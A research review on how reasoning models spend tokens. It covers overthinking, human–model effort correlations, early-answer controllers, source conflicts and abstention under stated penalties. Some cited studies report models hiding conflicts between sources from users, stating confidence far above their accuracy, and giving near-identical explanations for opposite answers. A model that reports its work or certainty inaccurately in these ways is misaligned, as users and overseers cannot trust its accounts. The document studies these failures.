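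The same data give a steadier estimate if the oracle chooses one token limit per question instead of a stopping point for every trace, because each measurement then combines 16 traces and 256 trial answers. With the best limits, average accuracy was about 76%, compared with 72.3% for full reasoning. Most of that gain must come from outside MATH-500, where even choosing the best stopping point in every trace raised accuracy by only 1.8 points. Longer reasoning therefore probably does lose some correct answers on harder science, programming and competition questions.

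### Which findings survive

Zhou, Rong and Lin tested open models with at most 8 billion parameters, only on mathematics and mostly with a limit of 4,096 tokens. About 40% of the traces in their two main models reached that limit. In one run with a limit of 16,384 tokens, 3.3% of traces lost an early right answer, compared with 2.5% when the researchers cut the same traces at 4,096. On AIME 2024, only 12 of 120 traces had a right answer early enough to lose. None of the 12 lost it, but so small a sample is weak evidence about harder problems. Current frontier models write much longer traces and could behave differently.

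The finding that models spend many tokens after reaching their answer still holds, because it doesn't depend on whether accuracy falls. Longer traces still tend to end in wrong answers more often, but the best remaining evidence that longer reasoning hurts accuracy comes from experiments that vary how much the same model reasons about the same questions.

In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, Gong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared effort settings on questions about what one person thinks another believes. On the HiToM benchmark, where beliefs are nested up to four levels deep, OpenAI's o3 was right 83.8% of the time at the lowest effort setting and 69.3% at the highest. Selection can't explain that fall, but a token limit might. Gong and colleagues limited outputs to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 8,000 characters of English, where they could set a limit. DeepSeek-R1's errors were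 most common in responses of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, about where such a limit would cut them off. Qwen3-8B scored 48.1% when it reasoned freely and 70.6% when the researchers ended its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer. Both results could come from models reaching the limit before they answered. On the ToMATO benchmark, where beliefs are less deeply nested, the effort setting made little difference.

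*SLMJury* (2026) reports that longer reasoning can make small models better or worse at judging answers. Qwen2.5-3B correctly judged 96.0% of solutions to GSM-Plus mathematics problems with a budget of 10 tokens, but only 85.5% with a budget of 8,192. The added errors were mostly on solutions with partly correct reasoning and a wrong final answer, where the judge followed the student's plausible steps instead of checking the result. On WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, longer reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%. The mathematics result resembles the base-rate puzzles, in which the evidence drifts towards the wrong answer.

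## People and reasoning models on the same puzzles

People also spend longer on some problems than on others, so their times offer another way to judge how models use tokens. In 2025 Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT gave people and reasoning models the same seven kinds of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. They timed the people but counted the models' reasoning tokens, because a model's response time depends too much on its hardware. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the models used more tokens on the problems that took people longer. Arithmetic took the least effort for both, and the grid puzzles took the most.

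Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report that human response time correlates with the length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. Within a task, the correlation averaged 0.57, so either measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other (0.57² = 0.32). Between task averages, the correlation was 0.97, though from only seven data points.

Later work extended the finding to other tasks. Davidson (2025), in *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks*, found that the reasoning effort of three frontier models predicted how long people took to make moderation decisions. In Arthur's *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), 120 people and seven reasoning models read the beginning and end of a short story and chose the better of two explanations for what had happened in between. After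 Arthur adjusted for text length, the correlations between human and model effort ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. Averaging the lengths of many traces per item raised the correlations, in one model from 0.41 to 0.55, so a single trace is a noisy measure of how much reasoning a problem requires.

Distilled models, which are trained to imitate a stronger model's traces, match people much less closely than the stronger model does. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.34 for models distilled from it. Many of the experiments on early exit and overthinking used distilled versions of R1, so their trace lengths may be a poorer guide to difficulty.

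### What trace length measures

Several researchers doubt that a longer trace means more thinking. In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) varied the length of gpt-oss-120b's traces on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the trace. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six tasks. The model also wrote about as many tokens to add two-digit numbers as to add single digits, although people took longer on the two-digit sums. Vankov and colleagues suggest that models learned from examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions, and may simply be reproducing that pattern.

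In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod and Stechly (2025) trained models from scratch on the written steps of A*, a standard search algorithm, as it solved mazes. They then compared the length of the models' traces with the number of steps A* needed. On unfamiliar mazes the two were only loosely related, and what correlation there was came from mazes that resembled the training examples. However, these models learned by imitation, which the distillation result suggests weakens the link between length and difficulty, so the link may be stronger in models trained by reinforcement learning.

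Hu and Wang answer the arithmetic objection with a larger set of 168 problems, written in digits or in words. They tested two models at three effort settings on easier and harder versions of the problems, such as sums without and with carrying. The models wrote longer traces for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying slowed people significantly when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words, and the larger model's traces showed the same difference. A general habit of writing more about problems that look hard would not easily produce that pattern.

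They also found that the correlation with human response times stayed the same at every effort setting. This is weaker evidence, because the setting hardly changed the length of the arithmetic traces. And they left out the grid puzzles, which matter most for understanding when a model gives up.

Another objection, from Marin Dujmović, is that people and models, like birds and cars, can behave alike in some measurable respect without working in the same way. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues replied that they were describing a regularity in the amount of reasoning, not claiming that people and models use the same algorithm. A trace also doesn't have to be a faithful record of the computation, any more than a person's account of their own thinking does. This makes the original finding more modest, but the modest version is enough for a stopping rule, because the user pays for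 every token whether or not it contributes to the answer.

### Successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle

A correlation across problems shows that people and models both take longer on harder problems, but not how they allocate further work once they run into difficulty. Two solvers could slow down on the same problems, yet one might drop an unpromising attempt while the other carried on. A June 2026 reanalysis of de Varda's data separates this allocation from the general slowdown on harder problems by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem.

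Suppose ten people try an easy puzzle and ten try a hard one. On the easy puzzle, nine succeed after 40 seconds each and one fails after 30. On the hard one, two succeed after 120 seconds each and eight fail after 90. Across both puzzles, failed attempts last 83 seconds on average and successful ones 55, even though successful attempts take longer on each puzzle. The overall averages differ in this way mostly because hard puzzles take longer and produce more failures.

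The reanalysis removes this effect by measuring each attempt against a baseline for that item. It uses the natural logarithm of duration, so differences in seconds and in tokens can both be read as percentages. The main data come from H-ARC, a collection of human attempts at puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. There were 4,091 human attempts and 1,637 traces from six open reasoning models.

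| Task | Successful human attempts, compared with failed ones | Successful model traces, compared with failed ones | Model slope minus human slope, joint analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid puzzles (H-ARC) | +0.24 (27% longer) | −0.27 (24% shorter) | −0.66 |
| Intuitive reasoning | +0.10 (11% longer, not significant) | −0.33 (28% shorter) | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning | +0.42 (52% longer) | +0.31 (36% longer) | −0.97 |

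On the grid puzzles, people spent longer on attempts that succeeded than on attempts that failed, whereas the models wrote more when they failed. The difference in slopes (95% interval −0.81 to −0.50) means that the ratio of successful to failed duration was about half as large for models as for people. This difference is larger than the gap between the first two columns because the joint analysis uses the same baseline for people and models on each puzzle.

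When puzzles are compared instead of attempts, people and models look alike, since both spent longer on the puzzles with lower success rates. The models therefore responded to difficulty much as people did, but they allocated their further work differently.

People and models also used the extra time differently. Longer human attempts contained more edits to the grid. Among model traces of comparable length, failed ones contained more hedging than successful ones.

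The intuitive-reasoning task, which asks for physical and social inferences from short stories, gave a similar but weaker result, since the human difference could be due to chance. The relational task asks whether a conclusion follows from statements about how things are ordered. Its result is much less secure, despite the large number in the last column. Each model made only 5 to 8 errors. When the reanalysis treated people and models separately, successful attempts were longer in both groups. The models' slope turned negative only in the joint analysis, so the result depends heavily on the assumption of a shared baseline.

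The models' results on the grid puzzles are also limited, because each model attempted each puzzle only once. The analysis therefore compares a model that solved a puzzle with a different model that did not, and the first may simply write more concisely. An analysis that allowed for differences between solvers still found a large gap in the same direction, as did comparisons of each model separately with people. In the comparisons with people, however, puzzle difficulty is measured largely from human attempts, and some puzzles may be much harder for a model than for a person. The data can't show that any particular model spends longer on its failures than on its successes at the same puzzle.

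The human records have a similar gap because they don't identify the participants. Some of the short failures may come from people who rushed through every puzzle, rather than from people who decided a particular puzzle wasn't worth more time.

Repeated sampling on other tasks provides some of the missing evidence for models. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that harder questions needed longer traces, but that shorter traces were preferable among those for the same question. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports several competition problems on which R1's accuracy rose with trace length, peaked and then fell. These results make it plausible that a single model's failed attempts tend to have long traces, but neither comparison includes people.

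### No rule for giving up, or no reason to

The calculations for very weak evidence showed that it is best to stop early on a hopeless question. A model that keeps going may lack a rule for stopping when it detects signs of poor progress. Or it may be able to detect poor progress, but have been trained with a penalty per token too small for stopping early to increase its reward.

If training rewards only correct answers and doesn't penalize using more tokens, continuing a failing attempt is worthwhile even when the chance of success is tiny. A model trained this way would persist on nearly hopeless puzzles even if it estimated its chances perfectly.

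Thinking always takes people time, and they seem to consider whether it is worth it. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12 million games and found that players thought longer in positions where more computation was more useful. The relationship was stronger in better players. People are far from perfect at this, however. Before guessing, Malhotra's players watched several cues that they knew were worthless.

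Unanswerable questions are a more direct test of giving up. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) used common-sense questions and school mathematics problems, some of which lacked necessary information. The 83 people in the analysis took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. They did respond to the stakes, taking about 13% longer when a question carried a larger bonus than when the instructions didn't mention its importance.

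The prompt warned the reasoning models that information might be missing and told them, if so, to abstain and stop reasoning as soon as possible. They still abstained less reliably than people, and their traces were at least as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. They identified the missing information within about the first quarter of a trace but kept writing, so failure to notice the problem can't explain most of the extra length.

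Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small models with a reward that penalised reasoning beyond the point where the trace had established whether anything was missing. Traces became 44% shorter on average, abstention improved by 14.7%, and the models kept their ability to answer the other questions. Models can therefore learn to give up, but this result is compatible with either explanation, because the reward both penalised surplus tokens and marked where they became surplus.

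Graves's network is better evidence that a time penalty can be enough, since with that penalty alone it learned to use no extra updates on random ID numbers. But it was much simpler than a reasoning model, and random digits are easier to recognise as hopeless than a grid puzzle whose rule the model hasn't found yet. For models trained only on correctness, the lack of a time penalty is the simpler explanation, since it predicts persistence without assuming any further defect. That doesn't mean adding a penalty would make them give up on the right puzzles.

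The reanalysis proposes an experiment to test whether the extra tokens in long attempts are useful. Researchers would give the same model many attempts at the same puzzle, assign each attempt a random token budget, and obtain the final answer in the same way every time. If accuracy kept rising with the budget, the long failures would be a side effect of a policy that solves more puzzles overall. If accuracy levelled off while traces kept growing, the extra tokens would be wasted.

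Researchers could then test the two explanations by training copies of the model with different penalties per token. If a higher penalty shortened traces mainly on the puzzles where accuracy had levelled off, the model could already detect when to give up, and its training had only lacked an incentive to do so. If the penalty shortened promising and hopeless attempts alike, the model would need a separate rule for giving up, such as a lower threshold for abandoning a trace.

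## Quick answers withheld and conflicting sources

A model that gives up on a puzzle does so late in its trace, but a system that already has a quick answer faces a similar decision at the start, when it chooses whether to reason at all. *When to Think Deeply* (He and Feng, 2026) describes a system called IDPR that makes this choice. A fast model drafts a short answer, and a small controller either releases it or withholds it and sends the question to a slower reasoning model. The idea comes from theories of how people suppress a response they have already formed, such as the one Frank proposed for the subthalamic nucleus, though He and Feng call the comparison only an analogy.

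### How IDPR decides

The fast model, based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, writes about five tokens. The controller receives the question, the quick answer and several measurements of that answer, including its length, the average log probability of its tokens, signs of repetition, and whether a program can find a final answer in the output.

Another input is the logit gap. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. The gap is the highest score minus the second highest, averaged over the answer. A small gap means the top two scores were close on average, so the gap is a rough measure of conflict.

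To train the controller, He and Feng ran the fast and slow models on the same questions and marked both answers. The controller learned to predict how much the slow answer would improve on the quick one and how many tokens it would take. It then computes

switch score = predicted gain − λ × predicted cost,

where λ sets the weight of the cost. If the score reaches a threshold τ, the controller withholds the quick answer.

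Suppose there is a 30% chance that slow reasoning would turn a wrong quick answer into a right one and a 20% chance that it would do the reverse. The predicted gain is then only 10 percentage points, even if the quick answer looks very doubtful. Zhou, Rong and Lin's comparison of commitment and verdict uses the same logic, but IDPR applies it before any reasoning begins.

He and Feng chose τ on 2,000 validation questions, taking the value that gave the highest accuracy within a limit on calls to the slow model. They then tested it on 5,000 other questions, half from the grade-school set GSM8K and half from harder mathematics. IDPR and the other rules in the table each sent 410 of these questions (8.2%) to the slow model. The last two columns follow from the reported accuracies and shares of corrections.

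| Rule for choosing the 410 questions | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always release the quick answer) | 47.90% | 0 | 0 |
| Random choice | 46.76% | 55 | 112 |
| Smallest logit gap | 47.84% | 47 | 50 |
| Lowest average log probability | 48.22% | 87 | 71 |
| IDPR | 48.92% | 111 | 60 |

IDPR's advantage over the log-probability rule came entirely from the harder questions. On GSM8K, the simpler rule did slightly better.

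He and Feng do not report how accurate the system would be if it always reasoned, but the random rule gives an estimate. On 410 randomly chosen questions, slow reasoning got 57 fewer right than quick answering did, so its accuracy was about 34%, compared with 48% for the quick answers. This is surprisingly low for a test that is half grade-school math. Some traces may have run out of tokens or ended in an answer that the scoring program could not read. With a better slow model, always reasoning might be more accurate than IDPR.

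Each slow call also used about 6,300 tokens, which works out at roughly 50,000 tokens for every additional right answer. IDPR is therefore worthwhile only if R, the number of tokens worth using to avoid an error, is above 50,000. On He and Feng's own utility measure, which subtracts a penalty for tokens used, always releasing the quick answer scored slightly higher than IDPR (0.479 against 0.473).

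The logit gap was a poor trigger. It led to fewer corrections than choosing questions at random, and the slow traces on those questions averaged about 8,700 tokens. Questions with a small gap seem to have been hard for the slow model too. A near tie between answers can be a sign of weak evidence, and the earlier calculations showed that very weak evidence justifies less work.

### Detecting conflict in a model's activations

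The logit gap reflects competition between outputs. A model's activations may also carry information about a conflict between its sources. For *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 5,781 sets of conflicting passages. Some contain false claims or faulty inferences, and others describe facts that changed over time. The rest differ in viewpoint or level of detail, or describe different people with the same name.

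For each set, the researchers made a consistent version, usually by removing the passages that caused the conflict. They then trained a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to tell the two versions apart. For most kinds of conflict, the probe reached an AUC above 0.85 in the middle and later layers. AUC is the chance that the probe scores a random conflicting input above a random consistent one, so guessing would give 0.5. GPT-OSS-20B gave similar results.

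The consistent versions often contained fewer passages, so the probe may have learned partly from length. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers also removed passages when news articles differed only in emphasis and framing, and the probe stayed near chance there. That failure matters in practice because users are most likely to miss subtle disagreements.

Detecting a conflict is also much easier than resolving it. On passages with faulty inferences, the best of seven models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right only 44.3% of the time. All seven relied too much on the first passage. When the researchers adjusted Llama's activations so that it used the passages more evenly, its accuracy on facts that had changed over time rose from 19.5% to 38.7%, so the model could make better use of the evidence it already had.

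Yang and colleagues studied conflicts between supplied passages. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also studied conflicts between a text and what the model had learned in training. They examined more than 7,500 reasoning traces from three models that process both images and text. A language model marked the stretches of each trace that drew on incompatible facts, and a linear probe detected conflicts between text and learned knowledge in these stretches with an AUC of about 0.98.

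That figure uses the highest score within each marked stretch, but a monitor would not know beforehand where the stretches were. Scored token by token, one of the probes missed 47% of conflict tokens and raised a false alarm on 11% of the others. If 5% of the tokens in a trace involve conflict, which is typical of these data, about four in five alarms would be false. A system that reasoned further at every alarm would waste much of that extra reasoning.

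### Whether reasoning finds the right source

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, tested DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without thinking. Each question came with text passages and a short list of facts from a database. The researchers planted wrong information in either the passages or the list, and warned the model that the sources might conflict. The table gives the percentage of questions with exactly the right answer.

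| Evidence needed | Source with errors | Without thinking: no conflict | Without thinking: conflict | With thinking: no conflict | With thinking: conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either source | Facts | 86.4 | 30.3 | 79.3 | 33.2 |
| Either source | Text | 86.4 | 53.4 | 79.3 | 40.2 |
| Both sources | Facts | 52.8 | 26.7 | 54.9 | 37.0 |
| Both sources | Text | 74.2 | 51.9 | 81.9 | 39.3 |

Thinking helped when the listed facts were wrong and hurt when the text was wrong. The clearest case is the last row, where the thinking version was almost eight points better without a conflict and more than twelve points worse with one.

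The reasoning traces suggest why. Models often justified trusting the text by its detail, which is weak evidence that it is true. In one example, the listed fact correctly gave New York City as Richard Nixon's place of death, while an invented passage gave Los Angeles. When asked to reason step by step, GPT-4o answered Los Angeles, on the stated grounds that the passage gave more context and was therefore more reliable.

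Zhao and colleagues also tried a prompt that made models list every candidate answer with an explanation before choosing. On questions that needed both sources, this raised the accuracy of DeepSeek's thinking version from 37.0% to 42.6% when the facts were wrong and from 39.3% to 43.7% when the text was wrong. On questions that either source could answer, it lowered accuracy from 40.2% to 36.5% when the text was wrong.

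Thinking helps with some conflicts between sources. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking than without. In 38.4% of them, the version without thinking had failed to compare or reconcile conflicting documents. The analysis covers only cases where thinking helped, so it cannot show how often thinking makes things worse.

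Which source a model should rely on also depends on the task. *Task Matters* (2025) found that the same passage can help or harm, depending on whether the task calls for what the document says or for what the model already knows. Conflict between the two had little effect on tasks that needed almost no knowledge. A model should follow a mistaken report when asked to summarise it but not when asked for the truth, so it needs to work out what it is being asked before it weighs the evidence.

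### Switching answers with nearly the same reasoning

If a model's reasoning determined which source it followed, its reasons should change when its choice does. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested this with 200 factual questions and eight models, counting versions with and without thinking as separate models. An earlier paper, *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), examined when models follow a document that contradicts their training.

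The comparison tested the model on obscure facts with two prompts. One presented a source whose false claim contradicted the model's earlier answer. The other showed the same claim, warned that it might be wrong, and told the model to answer from its own knowledge. Among pairs in which the model clearly chose a side both times, it switched sides between prompts in 71 (19.6%). Because the prompts set different tasks, a switch is not necessarily a fault.

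The written reasoning changed very little. On a similarity measure where identical texts score 1, the two explanations averaged 0.784 when the answer switched and 0.817 when it stayed the same. Explanations of unrelated questions averaged 0.140. Both times Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked about Tsutomu Seki, it recalled that he was an astronomer, discovered a comet and taught guitar. It then accepted once that he might be a politician and rejected the claim the other time, with a stated confidence of 4 out of 5 in both cases.

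Because this measure mostly captures the topic of a text, and one changed sentence can reverse a conclusion, the result does not prove that the reasoning had no influence. It does show that a long, well-informed explanation is weak evidence that the model chose the right source. Stated confidence was slightly more useful, since models with lower confidence were more likely to follow the document. But on obscure questions, whether a model had known the fact explained only about 2% of the variation in its confidence.

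Users may not learn about the conflict. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, gave five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, documents that contradicted facts the models could reliably recall. Only about a third of the answers to multiple-choice questions mentioned the conflict. For Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open models, the reasoning mentioned it considerably more often than the answers did.

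In a second test, the researchers embedded the documents in realistic requests, some with low stakes, such as updating personal notes, and some with high stakes, such as drafting an official leaflet. The stakes made little difference to how often models reported a conflict, but detection fell from nearly 100% for the least plausible documents to about 25% for the most plausible. A designer therefore cannot assume that a model will check a document more carefully because the task is important.

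### Conflicts that more work can settle

The right response to a conflict depends on what could settle it. Suppose a shop raises a price by 20% and later cuts it by 20%. The quick answer is that the price is back where it started, but another line of reasoning gives a price 4% lower. The question contains everything the model needs to settle the conflict, so it should think longer. Multiplying 1.2 by 0.8 gives 0.96, so the second answer is correct.

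The calculation also shows that the quick answer is wrong because the cut applies to the higher price. Finding the mistake in the rejected answer is better evidence than repeating the preferred one. The model in the false-hint experiment faced this kind of conflict and nearly always recovered when it had time to redo the mathematics. If the answers still conflict after more work, the model should use a calculator or another independent check, as with a split vote, and abstain if it has none.

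### Conflicts that need another source

Suppose a clinic's leaflet gives the maximum daily dose of a drug as four tablets, while the model learned in training that it is three. One of the two figures is correct. The model's memory is right about 90% of such facts and leaflets are right about 80% of the time, with independent errors. The odds in favour of three tablets are then

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.8) = 2.25 to 1,

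or 69%. More thought will not help much, because nothing in the prompt shows which source is wrong. The model should look for new evidence, such as the manufacturer's current label.

If the label is right 95% of the time and gives three, the odds in favour of three rise to about 43 to 1, a probability of 98%. If it gives four, the odds become 8.4 to 1 in favour of four, or 89%. An 89% probability is still too uncertain for a drug dose, so the model should check another source or refer the user to a pharmacist. If it cannot look anything up, it should report the disagreement and decline to recommend a dose.

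The new source has to be independent of the leaflet. If the leaflet is newer than the model's training data, the recommended dose may have changed, so the model should give its memory less weight.

### Conflicts that no evidence can settle

Suppose a user has saved a note asking an assistant never to book flights that leave before 9 a.m., then asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon, which leaves at 6:40 a.m. Looking up more fares will not reveal whether the user cares more about the price or the departure time, so the assistant should ask before it books. For a choice that is easy to reverse, such as the name of a column in a draft spreadsheet, it can pick one option and tell the user that it did.

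Values can conflict in the same way. If a family disagrees about whether an elderly parent should move into care, facts about falls and costs can inform the decision, but they do not determine how to weigh safety against independence. The model can explain the considerations but should leave the choice to the people involved.

More material can even make such conflicts harder to handle. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) added related but irrelevant memories to conflicts about a user's preferences. This weakened the models' reasoning about the conflicts more consistently than their ability to notice them.

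Agents seem to rarely ask the user about conflicting instructions. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open models incompatible instructions from operators, users, tools and saved notes, and scored almost 1.9 million replies. When both instructions were in the same message and a model followed one of them, it chose the earlier one 72 to 95% of the time. At most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of two instructions mentioned the conflict or hedged. This count relied on keywords and left out replies that followed neither instruction, some of which may have asked the user.

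When the prompt stated which instruction had priority, thinking helped Qwen3.5-122B follow that rule. Among replies that chose an instruction, the share that followed the rule was 95.4% with thinking on, up from 75.7%. More reasoning can resolve a conflict when there is a priority rule to apply, but without one, a longer trace may only add justification for an arbitrary choice.

### The missing test of a conflict-triggered threshold

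A direct test would measure conflict while a model reasons and require more evidence when the conflict is high. No such test seems to have been published. The logit-gap rule in He and Feng's comparison comes close. It started slow reasoning when candidates had similar logits, but it did not change how much evidence the slow model needed before stopping.

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) measured conflict between two beliefs by how evenly a model's activations supported them. When told to prioritise the user, models adopted the user's suggestion in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict ones. They therefore followed the instruction more often when conflict was high, which is different from collecting more evidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) proposes that models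 decide whether to abstain by comparing their confidence with a threshold. Its experiments used single-token answers, and it leaves open whether models also do this during explicit reasoning.

Tang and colleagues used a conflict signal during reasoning to favour next tokens that were less likely to involve conflict. On one model, this reduced the rate of conflict between image and text from 10% to 2%. It did not reduce conflict between text and training on the same model, where the share of supported claims also fell slightly. Steering a model away from conflict could hide a disagreement that the model should examine.

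A fair experiment would compare a threshold that rises with conflict against a constant threshold, with the same average token use for both. It would also report results separately for conflicts that more work can settle and those that need a new source or a decision from the user. Otherwise, gains on mathematics problems could hide reasoning wasted on questions about drug leaflets or flight bookings.

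## Stated penalties for wrong answers

In Luo and colleagues' test, the models had to infer that an official leaflet matters more than personal notes. A user or developer can instead state the stakes in the prompt by telling the model how many points it will lose for a wrong answer. Researchers can then easily calculate the best decision and check whether the model makes it.

### The answering rule

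Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and abstaining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is q, answering has an expected score of

q − L(1 − q).

The expected score is above zero when q is greater than L/(1 + L), so the model should answer above that threshold and abstain below it. C. K. Chow analysed this kind of rule in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input.

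| Penalty, L | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% | Expected score at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 |

An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth giving when a mistake loses 1 or 3 points, but not when it loses 9.

The confidence threshold for answering rises if abstaining is useful in itself, for instance because a pharmacist will take over the question. If abstaining is worth v points and the penalty for a wrong answer is L, the threshold becomes (L + v)/(1 + L). With a penalty of 9 and a v of 0.5, it rises from 90% to 95%.

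The rule also needs an accurate value for q. At a penalty of 3, a model that estimates a 90% chance of being right calculates an expected gain of 0.6 points per answer, but if it is right only 70% of the time, it loses an average of 0.2 points per answer.

### Stating the threshold in the prompt

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so the best policy is to answer every question, guessing when unsure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued that this scoring encourages models to invent plausible answers, and proposed stating a confidence threshold in each question's instructions. They developed the idea in a *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

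One example uses SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Under ordinary scoring, OpenAI's o4-mini did slightly better than GPT-5-mini, although it answered almost everything and got more than three-quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two, presumably because the rule did not penalize guessing.

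A prompt can state the same rule as a penalty for errors or as partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0.75 and a wrong answer earns 0, subtracting 0.75 from each and dividing by 0.25 gives 1, 0 and −3. A penalty of 3 and a credit of 75% therefore lead to the same decisions. (The 2025 preprint pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

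If the penalty for a wrong answer is unstated, a cautious model will do better than a bold one when the penalty turns out to be high, and worse when it turns out to be low. Stating the penalty lets one model do well in both cases by changing how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. An auditor can measure it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different stated thresholds, without asking the model to report its confidence as a number.

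The *Nature* article tested four reasoning models on 4,326 SimpleQA questions with stated thresholds of 0, 50%, 75% and 90%. All four abstained more as the threshold rose. The table gives their average scores with 1 point deducted for each wrong answer.

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Penalty stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
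| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

In the consistency check, the model answered twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. The check raised every score in the last column. But under ordinary scoring with no stated rule, it lowered every model's accuracy (GPT-5's fell from 49% to 42%), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

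At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. They adjusted in the right direction, but too little. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely state a threshold, so a developer would usually have to supply it.

### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that the size of the penalty had almost no effect on whether models answered. Their test, RiskEval, used questions from GSM8K, GPQA Diamond and HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a set of very hard academic questions. It stated penalties from 0.1 to 100, which correspond to confidence thresholds for answering of 9% to 99%. Even at the highest penalties, the models still answered nearly every question. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, and telling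 them to use it when deciding whether to answer made little difference.

The researchers then applied the answering rule outside the model, keeping an answer only if the model's stated confidence was high enough for the penalty. The table gives results for four of the models on HLE, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are scaled so that different penalties can be compared, and always abstaining would score 0.

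| Model | Average stated confidence | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the rule applied outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 50 points | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 58 points | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 48 points | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with thinking | 76% | 47 points | −0.61 | −0.03 |

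Wang and colleagues conclude that models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it. The HLE results are better evidence of the failure to act than of the useful information. Stated confidence was far too high, and even with the rule applied, every model scored worse than if it had always abstained. Much of the improvement probably came from abstaining more often rather than from recognising which answers were right.

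### Confidence and abstention in GPT-4o

When abstaining is one of the listed options, a model's confidence influences whether it answers. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions and first measured GPT-4o's confidence without letting it abstain. They then repeated the questions with abstention as a fifth option, and GPT-4o chose it 56.6% of the time. Its earlier confidence predicted these choices much better than question difficulty did. At a confidence of about 77%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.

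To test whether confidence causes abstention, the researchers altered the activations of an open model, Gemma 3 27B. They computed the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence.

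Finally, they told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold, but the model switched at the wrong point. In the statistical model they fitted, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when

stated threshold = 1.8 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percent. A model that followed the instruction would switch where the two were equal. GPT-4o was far more cautious, and with a confidence of 80% it already had even odds of abstaining at a stated threshold of 46%. The prompt may have encouraged this. It described abstaining as asking for advice from a model that knew all the answers, which is worth more than zero points and justifies a higher threshold.

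The prompt's wording also affected how often Gemma abstained. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the most effective one. If the wording of the option to abstain can change the abstention rate this much, a high rate is poor evidence that a model is comparing its confidence with a threshold.

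### Offering abstention and raising the threshold

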